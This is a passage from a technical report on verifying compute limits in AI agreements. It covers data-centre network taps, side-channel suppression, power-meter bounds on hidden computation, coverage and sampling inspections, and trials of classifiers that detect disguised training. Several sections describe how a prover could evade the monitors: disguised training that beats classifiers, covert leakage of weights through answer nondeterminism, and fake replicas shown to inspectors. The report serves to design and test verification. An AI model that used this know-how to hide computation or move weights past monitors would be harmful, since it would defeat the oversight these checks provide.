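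The 2026 paper covers how to capture evidence and assumes that a separate facility will check it. The later working draft puts that facility inside the prover's site, so confidential data never leave, even encrypted. At least three sets of machines would run the same check, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and a verdict would leave the site only if they agreed.

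Re-running AI work quickly takes ordinary accelerators, which the verifier may distrust. The draft's solution is to give these accelerators the declared inputs but not the declared result, so they can't copy it to pass the check. A small trusted processor then compares their result with the declared one.

If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, the cause might be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya regards this as a serious weakness, because a prover could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and a verifier who treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but the draft doesn't specify a procedure.

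Checking a training run is harder than checking a single answer. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running random stretches of training between two saved copies of the weights, which would show that the declared data and code lead from one copy to the next. The verifier would also need tests to show that the prover did the work and didn't construct a plausible record afterwards. One such test is whether the model remembers its most recent training data. It is still unclear which set of tests would be enough.

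No one has yet built the complete gateway. The software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built a device that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, but they assume that one party trusts the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

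### Taps at the edge and taps inside

Traffic at the edge of a data centre is cheap to monitor because answering users produces little of it for the amount of computing involved. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a group of 256 Nvidia accelerators of the H100's generation can produce 385,000 tokens per second. A service that sends each token as soon as it is ready uses about 250 bytes per token, so the group would send 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, per second. At that rate, a site with 200,000 accelerators would send about 600 gigabits per second.

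The cost estimate allows for 100 times this traffic. It covers only parts: about 150 field-programmable gate arrays (chips whose circuits the buyer configures) at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost about $9.3 billion, so the parts would add just under 0.01 percent. The actual mix of traffic at such sites is an open question, but even if the estimate were ten times too low, the parts would add less than 0.1 percent.

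The prover would also have to store the traffic, about 6.5 petabytes a day at 600 gigabits per second. Most of it is repetitive packaging that should compress well, and Cankaya and colleagues consider the storage a negligible part of a data centre's cost. Keeping users' messages for years might be a bigger legal problem than a technical one.

| Position of the tap | What it could record | Estimated share of site's cost | Main obstacle |
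|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Requests, answers and files that cross the boundary | Under 0.01% | Needs a sealed site |
| Storage network | Which datasets and weights the machines load or save | 0.3–0.5% | Splitters weaken the light |
| Optical links between accelerators | Gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% | Too much data to record in full |
| Copper links within a rack | Traffic over NVLink | No estimate | Manufacturers have to cooperate |

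Taps inside the site are harder because the traffic is much heavier and the machines tolerate less delay. A gateway that holds packets for ten milliseconds hardly affects someone waiting for an answer, but it could seriously slow accelerators that exchange data many times within a training step. Cankaya therefore prefers passive splitters and random samples for these links. A splitter adds no delay, but it divides the light between two paths, and engineers do not yet know whether enough light would reach each receiver.

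Copper cables can't be split this way. Either the monitor has to read the electrical signal and send it on, or the switch has to provide a copy. Both methods require help from a manufacturer and at least a year of preparation before production could start. NVLink in an NVL72 rack runs over copper, so outside taps miss NVLink traffic, as interlocks on the NICs do. This gap is larger in Google's systems, where a group of connected TPUs can exceed 9,000 chips. Cankaya notes that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one group without sending data through a tap between groups.

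Edge taps avoid this difficulty by treating everything inside the site as unknown. They can record a model when it leaves the site, but they can't count the operations used to produce it.

### Sealing the boundary

Recording every cable is not enough, because signals can leave a building by other routes. Cankaya and colleagues assume that these routes are closed. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers how to close them. It reports the results of a three-week survey of published research, and nobody has prototyped or field-tested the defences it proposes.

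The survey's main proposal is to limit leakage to a few kilobits per second without trying to eliminate it. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter contains 5.6 × 10^11 bits. At 5 kilobits per second, moving it would take:

5.6 × 10^11 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, or about three and a half years

By then the model would probably be obsolete. The same limit would also make it impractical to train one model across the boundary, because the machines would have to exchange far more data.

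The defences rest on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise. The verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and raise the noise by adding unpredictable interference. Limiting a band one gigahertz wide to about 1 kilobit per second requires noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. MIRI cites existing enclosures that weaken signals by much more than this factor over some frequencies, though an AI rack also needs openings for power, cooling and data.

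Sensors would monitor for signals that should not be there, and inspectors would make unannounced visits to look for hidden equipment. A covert adversary has to evade all these defences every time, because a single detection would expose it. The verifier could increase the adversary's risk by keeping the exact sensitivity of its sensors secret.

The whole system would cost much more than the edge taps alone. The survey estimates that parts for a group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks, roughly ten to fifty times the share estimated for the taps. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and dismantling ten racks to look for hidden parts could destroy $40 million of hardware.

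The limit of 5 kilobits per second also doesn't yet hold for the tapped cables. A model's answers can vary slightly for innocent reasons, such as the order in which a chip rounds numbers. If the facility that re-runs the work accepts these variations, it can't rule out that they carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. For 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, which is 8,000 times the survey's target and enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

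This figure assumes that every accelerator is answering users at full speed and that the prover controls all the answers. The verifier could reduce the figure by requiring software that gives exactly the same result every time and a record of the settings needed to repeat that result. DeepSeek has released such software and reports little loss of speed. Cankaya and colleagues think that, until a verifier can rely on exact repetition, the model's answers will be by far the largest remaining leak through the gateway.

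A slow leak still matters if the prover wants to send out something smaller than a model. At 5 kilobits per second, 54 megabytes can leave in a day, enough for several million words. The limit would therefore make it hard to send out a secretly trained model, but it would not make it hard to send out the answers a secret model produced inside the site. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and say the verifier would need separate evidence of how much computing took place.

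### What a power meter cannot exclude

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply may provide evidence of hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the power used with the power the declared work should need. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a preprint from November, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much hidden work this comparison could miss. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work took place, which the verifier would have to confirm by other means.

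Their measure, β (beta), is the largest amount of hidden computation that the power record can't rule out, divided by the most the machine could do in the declared number format over the same period. If the machine could do 100 units of work and β is 0.1, it could have done up to 10 units of hidden work.

The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. Kimpson and colleagues describe the power P as:

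P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy used by each operation, and P₀ is the overhead, such as the power an idle chip uses. The meter measures only P. In tests on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre accelerator, r ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. With the format fixed at 16 bits, r still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules because the data and the distance it travelled varied.

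This uncertainty leads to an energy limit. The verifier has to accept any total that an honest run of the declared work could have used. If the work actually used less, the difference could have powered something else. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity taken up by declared work. The hidden work that the energy record allows is then at most:

h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + overhead allowance

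Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation can use, and r_hidden is the least a hidden one can use. The overhead allowance covers the uncertainty about P₀.

Capacity also limits hidden work, which has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The hidden work can be at most (1 − h) × γ, where γ (gamma) is the speed of its number format relative to the declared work's format. On an A100, 8-bit operations can run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so γ is 2.

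β is the smaller of the two limits. Heavier declared use leaves more unexplained energy but less free time, so the worst case lies in between. For the A100 it occurs when declared work takes up 42 percent of the machine:

- Energy limit: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16
- Capacity limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

Together, a power meter and a check on the declared number format can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster format than the declared one.

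The upper limit of 1.16 is deliberately cautious because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the undeclared work all use as little energy as possible at once. To test how much undeclared work could actually be hidden, Kimpson and colleagues compared honest runs on another A100 with runs that included undeclared work but used the same total energy. The undeclared work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity without failing the energy test, so the true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is too high for a meter to be the main check on a compute cap.

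### How further evidence would reduce β

A verifier may know more than the meter reading. In the table, each row adds a condition to those above it.

| Further condition | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the declared number format | 1.16 |
| It also observes the chip's clock speed and where the chip keeps its data | No figure |
| It re-runs the declared work to measure the energy needed | 0.34 |
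| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second condition is a serious obstacle because, according to Kimpson and colleagues, no verifier can currently observe the clock in a way that meets their requirements. The chip could report its own clock speed, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip again. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work leaves β at about 1, because the verifier may measure the energy at a different speed from the one the prover used.

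Re-running also requires the verifier's hardware to use almost the same energy per operation as the prover's. The β of 0.34 assumes a difference of 0.05 picojoules. Four A100s differed by about that much or less, but Kimpson and colleagues have not tested other models of accelerator. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

The largest proportional reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the prover's hidden computing does useful work. The operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured two versions of a working part of a language model, and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, compared with 0.51 for multiplying zeros. Other useful work might use less energy than these two examples, and a verifier who relied on the 0.071 figure would be assuming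 that the hidden work did not.

Frontier developers are likely to train in 16-bit formats, so a verifier concerned only with training might rule out hidden 8-bit work. Under that assumption, 1.16 falls to 0.66, and 0.34 falls to 0.23.

Even a fraction of 0.059 could be too much at a large site. At 10^15 operations per second each, 32,000 accelerators can perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the result for one chip applied to all of them, 5.9 percent of that total would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold of 10^25. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out the limit for many chips that share power and cooling.

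The experiment measured only A100s, one at a time, and took the energy readings from a counter on the chip, so it did not test an outside meter. An outside meter would also count the power lost in conversion and perhaps some of the cooling, making the overhead more uncertain and β larger. On the other hand, the calculation uses only total energy. Moment-to-moment changes in power might help a verifier distinguish training from other work, or show that the machine did not follow its declared schedule.

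### What this means for the five premises

| Premise behind a certificate | Taps at the edge | Power meter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All relevant paths pass the monitor | Supported for traffic entering and leaving a sealed site, but not for links inside | Not supported |
| 2. The readings are true | Supported by the design, but still untested in hardware | Supported if the meter and its wiring are secure |
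| 3. The readings show what work took place | Partly supported, through stored data and re-running | Weakly supported, and only for the total amount |
| 4. The verifier has joined all the records | Unnecessary for traffic within one site; still needed across sites | Not supported, because energy can't be tied to a model |
| 5. No contributing work ran on unmonitored hardware | Not supported for other sites | Not supported for other sites |

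Outside monitors help most with the second premise, because traffic hashes and outside meter readings don't depend on the accelerator reporting accurately. They can also cover chips already installed, if inspectors can seal the data centres.

Network taps and power meters don't help with a data centre that the verifier has never found. Like an interlock, an edge tap would record weights arriving from such a site but not the computing that produced them, and Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on how much information could be hidden in incoming data. Both approaches also depend on physical security at the monitored site, including inspections to confirm that nobody has altered the equipment.

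A verifier could use the guarantee processors' logs to see how much computing went into a model, and an edge tap to check whether the model that left the site was the one in the logs. The power meter could provide a rough check on the logged total, since with a large enough undercount, the metered energy use would be more than the declared work could explain.

However, encryption could prevent one monitor from helping another, because the verifier's checking system needs the key to any encrypted traffic. In the gateway design, the prover can store the keys and supply them once they are no longer in use. That fails if confidential computing keeps the keys inside the protected hardware, where even the site's owner can't retrieve them. The interlocks and taps would therefore need a shared way to release keys, worked out before either is installed in the data centre.

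## How observation coverage could be measured

Interlocks, network taps, power meters and chip registers each leave some computing unobserved. A verifier who combines them needs to know how much computing remains unobserved and whether it is enough to break the rule.

### Why a single percentage misleads

The important measure of coverage is how much computing the unmonitored accelerators can do. The prover decides where each job runs, so if monitors cover 98 percent of the accelerators, it can put all its restricted work on the other 2 percent. Covering 98 percent of the accelerators therefore doesn't guarantee that the verifier would see 98 percent of a violation.

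Suppose each accelerator can perform 10^15 operations per second and training uses 40 percent of that speed. If the prover has 10,000 accelerators, the unmonitored 200 can do the following amount of work in a year:

200 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations

That is a quarter of the European threshold of 10^25. If the prover has a million accelerators, the same 2 percent is 20,000 accelerators, which can do 2.5 × 10^26 operations, or 25 times the threshold. Coverage of 98 percent is therefore adequate for the smaller prover but nearly useless for the larger one.

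Percentages of traffic can mislead even more. The NVLink network in an NVL72 rack carries up to 130 terabytes per second. A monitor that read 98 percent of this traffic would miss 2.6 terabytes per second, enough to move the weights of a trillion-parameter model in less than a second. A monitor that works 98 percent of the time is off for about a week each year, long enough to copy a model many times but usually too short to train a large one.

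### Unrecorded capacity

A better measure is unrecorded capacity, the maximum amount of relevant computation that could have run in a given period without leaving a record. It is counted in operations, so the verifier can compare it directly with a compute cap. Kimpson and colleagues calculate a similar quantity, β, for power meters alone, as a share of the machine's capacity.

To confirm that one model stayed under a cap, the verifier adds the unrecorded capacity to the certified total and checks that the sum is below the cap. Ruling out any undeclared run above the cap requires the unrecorded capacity, including machines at every site the prover might have, to be below the cap.

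The table shows this calculation for an invented site with 10,000 monitored accelerators, which together can do 1.26 × 10^26 operations in a year at 40 percent utilisation.

| Gap | What the verifier knows | Share of capacity | Operations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered devices | 300 random checks found none, so up to 1 percent may be altered | 1% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Restarts | Monitors record nothing for five minutes after each restart | 3% | 3.8 × 10^24 |
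| CPUs, switches and other chips | Monitors do not count their arithmetic | 1% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Reported idle time | Nothing confirms that these accelerators were idle | 5% | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 10% | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The restart figure uses the rate from Meta's Llama 3 run, which had between eight and nine interruptions a day. The first input follows from the sampling formula below, and the remaining inputs are assumptions. The verifier adds the gaps together because a prover could use all of them at once.

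This site could not show that it had stayed below 10^25 undeclared operations, but it could easily show that for 10^26. The verifier can also use the table to decide what to fix. If the monitors started recording one minute after a restart, the total would fall to about 9.6 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. The total also depends on the period, since the same gaps would allow twice as much work over two years.

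The verifier also has to assume a utilisation rate. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, and that developers commonly reach about 50 percent in training. A cautious verifier might assume 50 percent instead of 40, which would raise its estimate of unrecorded capacity by a quarter.

### Seven measurements

No single test can supply all the inputs. The verifier needs at least these seven measurements:

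| Measurement | How to make it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interfaces | Take a sample of machines apart and compare them with the declared design | Connections and processors missing from the list |
| Traffic that must pass a monitor | Add up the capacity of every interface, then send test messages through each | The largest flow that could go unrecorded |
| Error rate of readings | Run workloads with a known size and type | Undercounting, and confusion between kinds of work |
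| Time with a working monitor | Compare the monitor's signed messages with power records | Hours when the machine ran unobserved |
| Reconciliation | Compare recorded work with available capacity | Accelerator time that nobody has explained |
| Leftover bandwidth | Transmit from inside the enclosure and listen outside | Data that could cross the boundary unrecorded |
| Share of chips with monitors | Compare production and sales records with the register of monitors | Accelerators outside the system |

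The inventory of interfaces comes first because a test of known connections cannot reveal an unknown one. MIRI's survey of side channels describes several levels of inspection. Inspectors could look over most of a data centre's groups of racks without opening them. Opening a server interrupts its work but can reveal an undeclared drive. Inspectors could also X-ray a component and compare it with one known to be sound, as is already common in searches for counterfeit electronics. Taking a component apart destroys it, so inspectors might reserve this for cheap parts that would make good hiding places. MIRI's author is unsure whether even destructive inspection would favour the verifier against the most capable states.

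Once the inventory is complete, the verifier can measure what share of traffic has to pass a monitor. In the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues, the intended share is 100 percent because taps cover every wire that carries information in or out. Test messages would show whether the installed system achieves that. If some left no record, the verifier would count the full speed of the interface that carried them as unmonitored, since it could not assume that the prover would use only part of that speed.

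The guarantee processor could sign a numbered message every second to measure operating time. A missing number would reveal a gap, and a separate power meter would show whether the accelerators were running during it. The test should include restarts, repairs and software updates, because a monitor that works perfectly during a steady run may miss them.

Inspectors can test leftover bandwidth by switching on a transmitter inside an enclosure and measuring the signal outside. The verifier then has to multiply the resulting rate by time to find how much data could leave. At 5 kilobits per second, 90 days is long enough to send out a model with nearly five billion parameters at one byte each.

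The share of all relevant chips that carry monitors is the hardest to measure, because the total is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten put the total at 20.2 million frontier chips, many with no publicly known location. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train across several sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, the total must also include chips in small data centres.

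Official records may not show where chips are now. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau holds licence applications and export filings, which show cumulative shipments. Most owners don't have to keep an inventory for the bureau, but data centres with "validated end user" status must keep one and report every six months. Requiring other owners to keep inventories would give inspectors a current list to check.

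### Reconciling recorded work with capacity

If guarantee processors recorded everything, a verifier could reconcile the records simply by adding the recorded work to the confirmed idle time and comparing the total with the site's full capacity. Any difference would be unexplained. A verifier with only outside measurements has to estimate at least one side of this comparison. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do so, each with a different kind of error.

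One way is to assume that the prover did its declared work efficiently. The verifier confirms how many operations the declared work needed and converts them into accelerator-hours:

accelerator-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose an honest developer uses all 10,000 accelerators for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation and declares the resulting 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the verifier assumes that 50 percent was achievable, the declared work accounts for only 80 percent of the hours. Another 7.8 × 10^24 operations could have been run in the remaining hours, so a developer with slightly inefficient software would appear to have a large gap in its declaration. If the verifier assumes 40 percent and the developer secretly achieves 50, the same number of undeclared operations could go undetected.

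Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could give honest developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since the developers would save on electricity. This help would reduce false alarms, but between rival states it would also transfer technology.

Another way to measure coverage is to compare an estimate of the operations the chips performed with the operations the declared work required. These numbers can differ for innocent reasons. During training, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An agreement could limit how much recalculation a developer may do. Banning it would make the comparison easier to check, but would make training much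 less efficient.

The verifier would also need a good estimate of the operations performed, which power readings alone don't provide. This method suits inference better than training because answering users involves no such recalculation by default.

The third possibility is to check each accelerator-hour for the pattern of power or traffic that the declared work should produce. The verifier can learn the pattern by running the same work on hardware it trusts. This doesn't require an estimate of utilisation, but a prover might manage to do the declared work in fewer hours while keeping the same pattern. Baker and colleagues suggest using this check alongside the efficiency assumption, because making the software much faster would probably change the pattern too.

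### How many devices to inspect

Reconciliation depends on monitors that nobody has altered, and inspectors can't take every device apart. They can check a random sample. If a fraction p of the devices is altered, a randomly chosen device is sound with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent choices are all sound is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one altered device is:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

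If 1 percent of devices are altered and 300 are checked at random, the chance of finding at least one altered device is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. That chance is almost the same whether the site has 10,000 devices or a million, as long as the altered fraction is the same. A 95 percent chance of detection requires roughly 3/p checks, where p is the altered fraction.

The verifier should choose p from the rule it wants to enforce. At 40 percent utilisation, about 800 accelerators can do 10^25 operations in a year. They make up 8 percent of a site with 10,000 accelerators, so 36 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. In a fleet of a million, they make up 0.08 percent, and the verifier needs about 3,700 checks for the same chance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies the same reasoning to training runs. Inspectors need to check only enough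 chips to catch at least one from each large run.

These numbers are correct only if each check finds an alteration when there is one. If a check finds it only with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. Restricted access can reduce the chance of detection much further. The table is for 10,000 accelerators in 139 racks, with 1 percent of them altered and about 300 checks.

| Conditions | Chance of finding an altered device |
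|---|---|
| Random choice, reliable checks | 95% |
| Each check finds half of the alterations | 78% |
| Each check finds one alteration in ten | 26% |
| The prover replaces half of the altered devices before the visit | 78% |
| All altered devices are in two racks, and inspectors check every device in four random racks | 6% |
| All altered devices are in an area closed to inspectors | 0% |

If each check has an independent 50 percent chance of success, the verifier can return to 95 percent by checking about 600 devices. That doesn't work if all the checks have the same blind spot. If there is an even chance that the inspectors' method cannot detect this kind of alteration at all, no number of checks can raise the overall chance of detection above 50 percent. Using two different methods on a smaller sample may be more valuable than doubling the sample.

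Checking 300 accelerators in four racks takes far less effort than checking 300 scattered ones, but if the alterations are concentrated in a few racks, it is much closer to making four checks than 300. Inspectors could instead check one or two devices in each rack they open, then move on to another rack.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, a 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that, after the real servers had gone to China, participants in the scheme showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. If these allegations are true, inspectors who only matched stickers to a list could have recorded every server they checked as present, no matter how many they picked at random.

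Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors receive the names of company representatives in advance, test whether the equipment works, and examine labels for tampering. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* has inspectors confirm that the chip's serial number, which is often burned into it and readable electronically, matches the one they requested. These steps make each check more reliable, which can matter more than the number of checks.

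The inspectors also have to be the ones who choose which chips to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that they name random chips by their unique identifiers and that the operator must then provide access. It recommends short notice and random timing to prevent cover-ups. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a variation in which owners must return randomly chosen chips at short notice. They rate this as potentially very effective, but nobody yet uses it to verify chip exports. If the chips are in a sealed rack, inspectors might have to request the whole rack.

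### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long experience with this kind of accounting. Baker and colleagues based their verification framework on the agency's distinction between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. For example, a chip census can describe every listed accelerator correctly but be incomplete because it omits a warehouse.

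Nuclear accounting starts with a balance. Suppose a plant begins the month with 100 kilograms of material, receives 20 and ships 15. Its books should show 105 kilograms. If inspectors measure 104.6, then 0.4 kilograms are unaccounted for, and they have to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. Their goals for quantity relate to how much material a weapon might need, and their goals for time relate to how long a state would take to turn the material into a weapon.

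A compute verifier could set goals the same way, such as a 95 percent chance of detecting 10^25 unrecorded operations within 90 days. Setting a time limit changes the sampling problem, because a prover that works faster needs more machines. To finish 10^25 operations in 90 days instead of a year, the prover in the earlier example would need about 3,200 of its 10,000 accelerators. Eight reliable random checks would then have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these machines. Slower violations use fewer machines and are harder to find by sampling, but they give the verifier more time to check.

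Some of the IAEA's methods would also apply. Its inspectors read instrument logs on site while the owner supervises, which protects the owner's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the owner check a random sample of the instruments for hidden functions, another practice from nuclear verification.

The balance itself transfers less well to computing. A shortfall in material persists, so inspectors who doubt their first result can weigh the remaining material again. But if a monitor fails for a day, nobody can later measure the accelerators to find out how many operations they did that day. The developer may keep the resulting model weights, but they fit on a few drives and are easy to copy, move or delete.

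Nuclear inspectors can also look for physical traces of undeclared work, but a finished training run leaves no comparable traces in the building. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists environmental sampling among the IAEA's methods, along with inspections, cameras, satellite images and material accounting. It credits the combination with uncovering undeclared enrichment in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations.

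A compute verifier has to create its evidence while the work is happening and protect it afterwards. Hashes and re-runs can test an existing record but can't recover a missing one, so the verifier has to count all the computing a chip could have done without a working monitor as unrecorded capacity.

Accelerators are easier to account for than the operations they perform because they are physical objects. Inspectors can count them, check the count against production and sales records, and return to count them again. The nuclear comparison applies much better to a chip register than to claims about what the registered chips did.

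### What existing trials have measured

Several groups have begun to measure error rates in interpreting readings, one of the seven measurements. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could recognise training from nine ordinary readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, including 421 runs of disguised training. Over five rounds, they designed new disguises and retrained the software to recognise them.

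| Test | Share of training detected |
|---|---|
| All workloads together, using runs the classifier had not seen | 98.9% |
| Disguised training on several GPUs, using a disguise the classifier had not seen | 99.6–100% |
| Disguises based on knowledge of the classifier, before retraining | 6–100% |
| The same group of disguises, after retraining on the others | 43–87% |
| The same group, after retraining on all of them | 100% |

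The results are encouraging for ordinary work and for multi-GPU training, which matters more to a verifier than single-GPU training. But the range from 43 to 87 percent is probably a better guide to how the classifier would perform against a state that had obtained a copy of it. The verifier also can't treat each accelerator as a separate trial with a 43 percent chance of detection, because a disguise that works on one may work on thousands running the same software.

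False alarms would be a problem too. In the first test, the classifier wrongly identified 3.06 percent of other work as training, mostly from readings taken over 30 seconds. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 accelerators answering users would produce about 300 false alarms every 30 seconds. The verifier could require repeated alarms before acting, or make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then need to measure the miss rate again.

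Rahman and Tajdari also assumed that the readings were genuine. They compared the reported power with readings from a plug-in meter on 49 workloads, but only on one desktop computer. They acknowledge that a real system would need protected readings, signed messages and a way to prove that nobody had replaced the classifier. The trial therefore tested whether genuine readings can identify training, but not whether a prover could falsify them.

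An outside sensor avoids some of that dependence. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a verifier-owned probe that measures the current supplied to a single GPU. The paper's dataset contains 1,610 recordings, 680 of them from attempts to mislead the monitor, and covers 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. The probe can take millions of readings per second but provides only one type of signal.

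*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) found that a false-alarm rate cannot reveal when training has contaminated a monitor's reference recordings. The monitor learns what permitted work looks like from these recordings. When they covered only one stage of inference, the monitor was already sounding an alarm at the start of 164 of 188 test episodes, so the fault was obvious. When they accidentally included some training, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. With clean reference data, it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of the permitted recordings used to set it up. That figure fell as more training entered the data, so a verifier who watched only the false alarms would have thought the monitor was improving.

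### Trials that would supply the missing numbers

The most useful next step would be a blind trial on production racks. An independent team would plant violations of known size at random times, with periods of ordinary work in between, and would not tell the monitor's operators when the violations occurred or how many there were. The team would give a third party a sealed schedule beforehand to prevent later disputes about what happened.

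The inspection formula also shows how large the trial should be. If the monitor detects all of 300 planted violations, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of violations of that kind. If it detects all of 60, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 5 percent. With one violation or one clean period per rack per day, ten racks could complete 300 of each in two months. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms in 300 clean periods, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 1 percent per rack per day, or about one false alarm a day at a site with 139 racks.

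Those limits apply only to the kinds of violation that the team planted. A monitor could detect most violations in a trial where they are obvious and still miss those of a capable state. The published results should therefore give separate miss rates for each kind and size of violation, along with the number of attempts, false alarms per rack and periods when the monitor was not working. The team could share details of successful deceptions only with the designers and verifiers.

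The same approach would work for the other measurements. The team could add a harmless undeclared component to some racks and see how often inspectors find it, which would give the value of d in the sampling formula. It could disconnect monitors without warning and check whether the records show the gap. To test reconciliation, it could run extra jobs of known sizes alongside declared work and see how small a job has to be before the accounts appear to balance. Planting occasional violations after the system enters service would help detect the silent failure found in the supply-current study.

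None of the three classifier studies was a trial of this kind. Rahman and Tajdari designed both the disguises and the classifier, and their largest machines had eight GPUs, compared with 72 in an NVL72 rack. The study with the verifier's own probe used one GPU. It is hard to find published miss rates for interface inventories, monitor downtime or capacity reconciliation on a production rack, or any blind trial of a complete system. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes and adversarial testing among the work still to be done.

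Some of this measurement could start before anyone builds a guarantee processor. Operators could measure how long their current monitoring software takes to resume after a restart, and independent inspectors could search existing racks for planted parts. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Trials on existing hardware would help show early in that period which gaps in coverage are too large for the rule's threshold.
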